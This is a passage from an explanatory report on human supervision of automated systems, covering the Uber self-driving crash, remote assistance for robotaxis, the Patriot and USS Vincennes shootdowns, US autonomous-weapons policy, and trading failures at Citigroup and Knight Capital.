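Someone watching the road would have had more time. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the street lighting was good enough to see the pedestrian. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. It put the last chance to stop by braking fully at about 2 seconds before impact, which may be slightly early. At the braking rate the police measured, a car travelling at 44 mph stops in about 21 metres, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1.1 seconds. The brakes also need a moment to take hold, so the last chance probably came between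 1 and 2 seconds before impact and had almost certainly passed by the time the operator looked up.

Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator had responded promptly to an alert that the system was disengaging, taking control 3 seconds later. That is close to the average that Zhang and colleagues found, but it is too long when the first alert comes 0.2 seconds before a collision.

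The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and the operator looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. But the NTSB also criticised Uber for managing a predictable risk badly. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and its managers rarely checked the video from the cameras facing its operators. It required operators to hold their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, which might reduce the time they needed to reach the controls but could not ensure that they watched the road.

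Uber had also turned off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking to avoid interference with its own driving system. In Volvo's simulations, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. With no action by the driver, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a British track test with a dummy and a bicycle, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed a great deal.

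A warning alone would have been less reliable, because a driver who took 2.15 seconds to respond to Volvo's warning would have started braking only 0.35 seconds before impact. Uber later kept Volvo's systems on, stopped discarding the history of objects, removed the one-second delay and allowed the car to brake hard to reduce the force of a crash.

### Sharing the steering wheel

Another approach is to keep the driver steering. In haptic shared control, the driver and the machine both apply force to the same wheel, so the driver can feel what the machine is doing and the machine can measure the driver's response. If the car drifts towards the edge of the lane, the wheel gently pushes back. The driver can follow or resist the push, so control can shift gradually without a formal takeover.

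In *Sharing Control With Haptics* (2012), Mulder, Abbink and Boer had 42 drivers steer through curves in a fixed-base simulator, both on their own and sharing control with an automatic controller. They also ran the controller with no driver input. Compared with ordinary steering, the largest sideways error was 11% smaller with shared control and 35% smaller with the controller alone. Drivers also reversed the direction of the wheel 16% less often with shared control. Shared control was less accurate than full automation on these curves, but it kept people involved in the driving.

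The difficulty comes when the driver and the machine disagree. In a simple design, the force the driver has to resist grows with the disagreement:

turning force = stiffness × (machine's wheel angle − driver's wheel angle)

If the two angles differ by 10 degrees and the stiffness is 0.2 newton-metres per degree, the driver must resist a turning force of 2 newton-metres. On a wheel with a radius of 20 centimetres, this is like holding up a one-kilogram bag at the rim. With a stiffness of 1, the bag would weigh five kilograms. A weak force is easy to overcome but easy to ignore. A strong one keeps an inattentive driver in the lane, but it could stop an attentive driver from swerving around an obstacle the machine has failed to detect.

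A driver who feels a push on the wheel also may not know whether the machine has detected a hazard or misread an old lane marking. A shared wheel therefore needs a preset limit on the machine's force, like the one in the redesigned MCAS, so that any driver can overcome it.

### Helping a driverless car from a distance

A driverless car sometimes needs human help, which a person elsewhere can provide in two main ways. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a network. In remote assistance, the person answers a request from the car or suggests a path, while the car's own system still handles the driving and collision avoidance.

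Remote driving has the same problem with delay as the remote microscope. Suppose the video takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the remote driver takes 0.55 seconds to choose a response, and the command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the car. In those 0.95 seconds, the car travels almost 13 metres at 30 mph, or about 4 metres at 10 mph. A low speed limit therefore makes remote driving much safer, but also unsuitable for most traffic.

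*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports on a US Senate investigation of seven companies. Tesla said its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, while most of the others said their staff only give advice. Waymo, which runs a large robotaxi service, told the senator that some US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane. This had happened only in training, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

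*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes how Aurora's driverless trucks get help. When a truck meets something like an unusual road closure, it sends a request, and a specialist supplies information or advice. The truck acts on this only if its system finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck must reach safety by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway. In a letter published with Interiano's, May Mobility describes a similar arrangement in which staff can approve a choice the car has proposed, but the car can still reject, adjust or delay it.

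This division of work suits the strengths of each side, with the car handling anything that needs a response within a fraction of a second and the person dealing with unusual situations that take longer to understand. Network delay then matters less. Waymo reported average one-way delays of 150 milliseconds to its US staff and 250 milliseconds to its overseas staff, who make up half of its remote assistance workforce. An extra tenth of a second makes little difference to someone who needs ten seconds to understand a blocked junction. Markey's office treats such differences as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. Delay would matter more if the car were still moving, because the advice might be out of date by the time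 it arrived.

Automated cars sometimes follow dangerous advice, although the companies also said that their cars would ignore it. According to Markey's office, an NTSB investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car often needs help because its system can't interpret the scene, so the system may also struggle to detect a wrong answer. The safety researcher Philip Koopman therefore argues that the question is whether the car and its remote assistant are safe enough together (Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*).

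Staffing could be a further limit. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Its cars provide more than 400,000 rides a week, so the assistants have at most about 1.8 minutes per ride. This may be enough if most rides need no help, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars request it. Demand can also peak suddenly. If a power cut made 500 cars request help at once and each request took 30 seconds, 70 assistants would need about four minutes to answer them all, and the cars would have to wait somewhere safe in the meantime.

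### The rules in late 2026

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced plans for a bill that would set requirements for the assistants' location and qualifications, network delay, and reporting. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that is due to run for a year, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

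In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of them, the draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating parties object.

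The draft leaves some questions about human control open. *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) notes that the draft refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, and proposes adding definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. These distinctions matter because a rule written for someone who answers questions remotely could be far too weak for someone who steers remotely. In October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group also asked for clearer rules on handing control back to a person inside the car. One of their requests is for a rule that an early notice to get ready does not count as the start of the handover (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Without that rule, a manufacturer might count the time a driver spends putting down a phone as part of the time allowed for taking control.

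## Missile defence under human supervision

An automated car can stop if its driver does not respond, but an air defence crew has no such fallback. The crew has to shoot down an incoming missile before it gets too close, while avoiding the irreversible mistake of shooting down an airliner or a friendly aircraft.

### How long a crew has

The crew's time depends mainly on how far away its radar can detect the missile. The curve of the Earth hides objects that fly low. With heights in metres, a radar can detect an object out to roughly

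distance in km = 4.1 × (√radar height + √object height)

A missile flying 5 metres above the water comes into view of a ship's radar 20 metres above the water at a distance of about 27.5 km. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile would arrive 92 seconds later. At 900 metres per second, it would arrive in 31 seconds.

The crew has even less time to act, because the ship's interceptor missile takes time to reach its target. Suppose the interceptor travels at 900 metres per second and has to hit the incoming missile at least 3 km from the ship. The crew then has about 78 seconds to launch against the slower missile and 24 seconds against the faster one.

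Radar can detect ballistic missiles from further away because they fly high, but they come down very fast. A missile 100 km away and closing at 1,500 metres per second arrives in 67 seconds. An attacker can also fire many missiles at once. If 12 come into view together and a crew needs 10 seconds to assess each, assessing them all takes two minutes.

### Consent and objection

Designers usually choose between two arrangements. In a consent arrangement, often called "human in the loop", the system tracks targets and recommends which to shoot, but fires only if a person authorises it. In an objection arrangement, often called "human on the loop", the system fires unless a person stops it.

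| | Consent | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| If the operator does nothing | The system holds fire | The system fires |
| Main danger if the operator is slow | A real missile gets through | The system hits a friendly aircraft |
| What the display must make clear | The evidence that this target is hostile | What the system is about to shoot, when, and any evidence against it |
| What the operator must do | Judge every target | Stay alert and catch the rare mistake |

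Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, needs an operator's consent to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator objects. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight, which gives them a few more seconds to correct a mistake.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley draws on more than 35 years of work on Patriot as an engineering psychologist. He accepts that defending against a massed missile attack requires a high level of automation, because operators could not keep up if they had to approve each shot. But he thinks people are very poor at monitoring a system that fires unless they object. After the accidents of 2003, an Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

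### Patriot before 2003

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies there, and commanders in a nuclear war would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where misidentifying a target is much easier. In automatic mode, its operators had few ways to influence the computer's decisions other than stopping it. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use this mode.

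Patriot crews began using automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, because semi-automatic mode was too slow against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came away confident in the system. It then reduced training and assigned less experienced crews. Hawley set out the dangers in a 1992 working paper. A specialist who investigated the 2003 shootings later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

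### The 2003 shootings

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

According to the British military's board of inquiry, this classification was based on the Tornado's flight path and its lack of response to an electronic identification signal. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The flight path criteria were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles in general rather than the few types Iraq might have had.

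The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide and little information to check the computer's label against. The crew's communications equipment had not arrived, so it lacked a direct link to headquarters. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, but a crew that believes a missile is heading for its radar has good reason not to wait.

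Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before the system fired, but left the computers in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who coordinated several batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the computers were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired once it was ready. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor's seeker locked on to a US Navy F-18. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

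Standby was supposed to restore human consent, but it meant that an order to ready the launchers could have different effects depending on the batteries' mode. The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or did not remember what a ready launcher would do in that mode. The pilots of the 737 MAX had a similar problem, because pulling back on the column had a different effect while MCAS was active. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptor. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

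After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers authorised the shot. This protected friendly aircraft but made Patriot almost useless against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too soon for crews to get permission. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The Army added checks to the firing process and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it did not lengthen training much. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

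The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published its own review in 2005. The board criticised the identification equipment, poor data sharing between air defence systems and the reliance on largely automatic operation. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

The board also pointed out the many opportunities for error. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in an area with some 60 Patriot batteries, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. If a radar tracks 1,000 friendly aircraft for every real missile, and the computer mistakes one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, half of its missile warnings are false even though it classifies 99.9% of aircraft correctly. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, two of which hit friendly aircraft.

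### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid without checking it enough. People may miss a problem because the aid did not report it, or follow wrong advice despite evidence against it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both errors in a 1999 experiment with students watching gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, these students noticed it only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges were accurate. Professionals, who have more at stake, are susceptible too. A 2012 review of computer advice in healthcare by Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

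The Tornado shooting fits this pattern only in part, because the Patriot crew had hardly any evidence against the computer's label, whereas the students ignored gauges in front of them. Accepting a label that is usually right is reasonable for someone who has a minute to decide and no way to check it. Warning such a crew about automation bias would do little good unless the display also showed why the computer had chosen the label and how well the evidence fitted other explanations.

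Distrust of the automation can also cause harm. Hawley notes that operators who give it too little freedom can slow the response to a real attack. He wants crews to learn from experience when the system is reliable and when it needs closer checking.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correct data showing that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew misread it.

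The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. A crew member reported a military identification signal, and the crew came to believe the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. Nobody on the airliner answered the ship's radio warnings. Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's recordings later showed that it had climbed steadily. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of a possible threat.

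The large screens in front of the captain showed the aircraft's position and course but not its altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on a smaller display, which did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to work out the trend from successive readings, as with the meter that shows only a tank's water level, and they had to do so during a gun battle. An arrow beside the altitude would have shown the trend directly.

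The Navy's investigation attributed the misreading to stress and expectation. Once crew members believed they were under attack, they interpreted the data to fit that belief. Later analysts proposed that a change in track numbers also contributed. The system had given the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to a distant aircraft that was descending, so someone who asked about the old number could have received the other aircraft's data. The commander of the nearby frigate USS Sides, which was not fighting gunboats, judged that the airliner was no threat.

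The Vincennes fired only after human consent, so requiring consent would not have prevented the shooting. The Patriot crews needed a more accurate classification and independent evidence to check it against, while the Vincennes crew needed a clearer display of data that was already correct. The two kinds of failure may still share a cause. *Machine Failing* (2024) includes both in its case studies of how flaws in buying and developing military software contribute to accidents.

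### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

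The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said in 2026 that an operator had always been "in the loop" under the directive, but the phrase does not appear in the 2023 text. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version.

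The directive's rules for interfaces are more specific. An interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions they need to take and which the system will take. It must also give clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. An interface that met these rules at every level of command should have shown the tactical director in 2003 that readying a launcher would fire it.

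The directive addresses time mainly in its definition of an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, which must allow operators to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This implies that the operators' response time must be shorter than the time budget, but the directive gives no figure for either and no method for measuring them.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if their intended targets are equipment rather than people. The exemption therefore covers the weapons that give operators the least time, although these must still meet the rules on interfaces and testing. It has a reasonable basis, because people on a base under attack need a fast defence and an incoming missile is easier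 to recognise than many other targets. However, computers can still misidentify missiles, and the Tornado's crew died because one classified their aircraft as a missile.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. Hawley's experience suggests a more basic weakness, since Patriot was already subject to a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. Officials considered the requirement met even when it meant little more than having someone at the console.

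On 5 June 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September as part of a wider effort to speed up military use of AI. Ruben Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defence secretary that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire, and that adversaries might deliberately provoke such incidents in hastily deployed systems. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The 2023 text applies until the Pentagon issues a replacement.

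Congress may write some of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill would require human judgment, enough monitoring data for operators, a way to intervene, records of how a system selected its targets, and a fail-safe that enables manual control. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and fast for people to control directly, so the fail-safe would be a weak safeguard in them.

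### Limits set before an engagement

When there is no time for judgment during an attack, people can exercise it beforehand by limiting what a weapon may fire at, where and when. The directive requires autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intends. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get an operator's input.

A time limit on automatic fire can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose a friendly aircraft crosses a defended area every 20 minutes on average, and the system mistakes one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. In a full day of automatic operation, it would track 72 aircraft and have about a 7% chance of at least one mistake. If the commander allowed automatic fire only during a ten-minute attack, the chance would be about 0.05%. Keeping friendly aircraft away for those ten minutes would reduce it further.

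Limits on target type depend on accurate classification. A rule that Patriot could fire only at objects on a ballistic path would have saved the Tornado but not the F-18, because the false track in that case looked like a ballistic missile.

Setting limits in advance also gives commanders time to consult lawyers, check flight plans and use information that a crew could not absorb in a minute. The objection is that approving an area and a type of target is too remote from the shot to count as human control. The person who sets the limits does not see what the weapon hits, and conditions may have changed by then. The laws of war require an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and that harm depends partly on who is near the target at the time.

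Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and at 40 km/h a tank could be 13 km from its original position. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks, or whether the commander would be responsible if the drones broke the laws of war.

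This objection is much stronger for a drone that searches for targets over a wide area than for a battery that defends a base for ten minutes. A commander who sets limits has meaningful control only if they can predict fairly well what the weapon will encounter. Such prediction is easier over a short period in closed airspace than over several hours on a road that civilians also use.

### International talks

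Governments have debated autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in March that 128 states were discussing a non-binding text that required consensus, so any one of them could block it.

The draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, one delegation wanted to prohibit systems that do not allow such control, as well as unpredictable systems. The effect on missile defence would depend heavily on what "context-appropriate" means. Requiring consent for each shot would rule out the automatic modes that crews use against massed attacks, while accepting any limits set in advance might exclude very little.

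In August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate a binding agreement based on the draft, 66 of them parties to the convention. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the expert talks ended on 5 September with a weakened report, although support for negotiations had reached a record level. This left the convention's review conference to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *Seventh CCW Review Conference* lists the meeting for 16–20 November 2026 in Geneva.

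## Trading errors and automatic limits in financial markets

An air defence crew cannot undo a launch that hits the wrong aircraft, but traders can cancel an order to buy or sell shares until somebody accepts it. However, computers place and match orders in thousandths of a second, so a person who makes a mistake may not discover it until much of the order has gone through. Banks and exchanges therefore rely heavily on preset limits and automatic stops.

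### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created orders to sell $444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. Most of the details below come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

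The trader was selling a basket, a group of shares traded together, to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The usual tool for working out the basket's contents was unavailable, so the trader entered it directly into the order system. The system accepted the basket's size either in dollars or in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, and each unit was worth about $7,684.

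| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:54 | Trader enters 58 million as a number of units |
| 08:56 | Trader overrides an alert containing 711 warnings, then confirms the basket |
| 08:56:40 | An algorithm begins selling |
| Within about 5 minutes | An index of European shares is just over 4% below its previous close |
| 09:07 | Trader checks a separate risk display and sees that something is wrong |
| 09:10:30 | Trader cancels the remaining orders |
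| 09:31 | A monitoring team sends its first e-mail about the problem |

Several controls reduced the basket on its way to the market:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Original basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by limits in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on to the trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
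| Passed to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The amount "blocked" depends on which stages are counted. It is $248 billion at the order system, $255 billion with the seven rejected orders, and $418 billion, or 94% of the basket, with the suspended orders as well. The last two rows add up to $1.4 billion less than the $189 billion above them. This gap equals the amount sold, but rounding could also explain most of it. The algorithm had sold part of 283 of the 284 orders, including many that the controls later suspended. The $1.4 billion sold was 0.3% of the mistaken basket, but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell.

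### Visibility, confirmation and undo

The trader checked the size of the basket before sending it. One field was supposed to show the basket's value by multiplying the number of units by the index price. Because the price feed was down, the software used −1 as the price, and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them. A blank field would have been safer than a number that resembled the one the trader expected.

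The alert that followed showed only 18 of its 711 lines at a time. Reading all 40 screens at two seconds a line would have taken 24 minutes, longer than the whole incident. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 warnings about hard blocks, which are limits that a trader cannot override. The rest were about soft blocks, and the trader could cancel everything or override all the soft blocks with one click, without scrolling down.

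One soft block covered the actual mistake, because it applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. But the software needed the missing price data to calculate the total, so it warned only that it could not find the value. The hard blocks applied to each order separately. Fifty-eight orders in the basket triggered them, which was strong evidence that the whole basket was wrong, but the software removed only those 58 and let the trader send the other 291.

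Too many warnings can train people to ignore them. Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a law firm's commentary on the case, compares the alert to the terms and conditions that people accept online without reading.

The final confirmation box had none of these faults. It correctly showed 291 orders worth about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, but the trader clicked OK. Showing the right number was therefore not enough. The trader had already checked the value once and dismissed one box, and probably saw the second as a formality. A box that required the trader to retype the intended value, and compared it with the basket's value, would have been harder to dismiss by habit.

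The trader could only partly undo the error, because cancelling the order could not reverse completed sales. The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day to get a good price. This also acted as an enforced delay, so most of the shares were still unsold when the trader cancelled. But the algorithm sold an average of $1.7 million of shares a second and passed the intended $58 million in about 34 seconds. The trader took three and a half minutes to cancel after first noticing the problem, partly because it took several attempts. The incident cost Citigroup $48 million.

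Other people had the information to stop the selling sooner. The trading system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds of the start. The desk that normally monitored these alerts had handed the task to another desk because of staff leave. The covering desk was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market. It called other trading desks and checked the news for a cause, but did not connect the fall to Citigroup's own orders. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the PRA. That team sent its e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

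The filtering was a poor solution to a real problem. In an earlier incident in May 2018, Citigroup's staff had to work through alerts in the order they arrived because the software did not rank them by size or urgency. They saw that an exchange had rejected a large purchase, but did not notice until after trading closed that the sale meant to balance it had also been rejected. The firm lost $2.7 million. Ranking the alerts, or grouping those from the same basket, would have given staff fewer alerts to read without hiding the largest ones.

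The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the 2022 incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but London did not get one until 11 days after the error. The London limit was $4 billion, about 69 times the size of the intended trade, so it would still allow some very large mistakes. Citigroup also cut the limit for each order from $2 billion to $250 million. The 291 orders that got through averaged about $670 million each, which is below the old limit but above the new one.

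### Knight Capital

At Citigroup, the trader recognised the error within minutes of seeing an accurate display of the firm's position. On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, could not work out in 45 minutes what their own software was doing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened.

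Knight's order router took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. A technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a marker that activated it. The function originally counted completed trades to determine when to stop. Engineers had moved the counter in 2005 and never tested the function again, so it now sent orders indefinitely.

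The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It eventually lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute of trading.

The first sign of trouble had come at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, when Knight's systems sent staff the first of 97 e-mails that named the router and the disused function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but they could not tell where the trades were coming from because the account collected unmatched trades from several sources. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

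The staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. Reversing the latest change is normally a sensible response to a software fault, but here the failed server did not have the change. The technicians looked for the cause while the router was still trading. Disconnecting the router would not have required understanding the fault, but Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

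An automatic stop could have acted almost immediately. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could block orders. At the average rate at which the unwanted positions grew, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. The router also lacked a simple check that compared the orders going out with those coming in:

shares already traded + shares in the next order ≤ shares the customer ordered

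This check would have caught the error even if no one knew its cause. Pausing one broker's router also costs little compared with losing $10 million a minute, so the automatic stop that Bainbridge recommended suits this case well.

### The five-second pause in the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes in what is now known as the flash crash. One of the main markets involved was the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where investors trade the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Craig Donohue, CME's chief executive at the time, told regulators how an automatic pause interrupted the fall (*Statement of Craig S. Donohue*, 2010).

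Part of the fall came from stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a chosen level. Investors use them to limit losses, but one stop order can trigger another when there are few buyers. At 1:45 p.m. Chicago time, a stop order for 150 contracts at 1,062 points pushed the price down to 1,060.25. This triggered more stop orders, which pushed the price to 1,059. At that level, another order for 150 contracts took it to 1,056. The last six points of the fall took about 5 milliseconds, far less time than a person needs to react.

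The exchange's Stop Logic software checked whether activated stop orders would move the price by more than a set amount, which was six points for the E-mini. If so, it stopped matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. Traders could still enter new orders with a price limit and change or cancel existing ones. The pause kept sales from activating more stop orders and gave buyers time to arrive. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

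A five-second pause gives a trading program plenty of time to calculate new prices. In that time, a person who was already watching could cancel an order or make a simple bid, but could hardly find out why the market was falling. The pause worked without anyone having to understand the situation.

Donohue had an interest in presenting CME's system favourably, and the price might have recovered anyway. But the timing supports the claim. The futures stopped falling when the pause began, while some individual shares, which had no equivalent protection, kept falling. More than two minutes after the pause began, shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent. The pause was not the only difference, however, because the E-mini had far more buyers and sellers than many individual shares.

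Stopping trading on one exchange could also push selling onto others. The New York Stock Exchange switched trading in Procter & Gamble to a slower mode at 1:45:52 Chicago time, but the price kept falling for another 83 seconds. Donohue believed that orders had moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers and no comparable rule. Cancelling trades made at absurd prices caused further confusion, because stock exchanges had different and unclear standards for doing so.

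FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a joint advisory committee of US regulators thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after major news. That seems right, because a brief shortage of buyers can end as soon as programs update their prices, while people need longer to read an unexpected announcement and decide what it means. CME now also uses a related system that monitors how fast prices move and typically pauses trading for 2 to 10 seconds, according to Topstep Brokerage's *CME Velocity Logic*.

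### Limits, bands and kill switches

Current rules combine controls at individual firms with controls at exchanges:

| Control | What it does | Main rules that require it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Rejects an order that is too large or has an unreasonable price | US market access rule; MiFID II in Europe and the related UK rules |
| Price band | Prevents trades too far from a share's recent price | US Limit Up-Limit Down plan |
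| Market-wide halt | Stops trading in all shares after a large fall in an index | Rules of US exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body |
| Kill switch | Cancels all of a firm's unfilled orders immediately | MiFID II and the related UK rules |

The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010. It requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight was already subject to the rule when its router failed, and became the first firm to face enforcement under it, according to the SEC (2013). Knight's reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

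Linklaters identifies four hard blocks that British regulators now expect from firms like Citigroup. They cover the value of a basket, the value of each order, its size relative to normal trading in that share, and its price. The combination is useful because a $50 million order may be routine for a large company's shares but far too big for a small company's.

Limits also need regular adjustment. One of Citigroup's controls suspended an order when a share's price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and did not review it for more than two years. In the 2022 incident, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that the old threshold would have suspended more. But a threshold that is too low also suspends legitimate orders, which staff must then investigate and release.

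A kill switch protects less well against fast errors than a hard block, because someone has to notice the problem and decide to use it. It is still valuable for faults that nobody anticipated when setting the limits. However, like the Citigroup trader's cancellation, it affects only orders that have not yet gone through.

### Do expected halts speed up selling?

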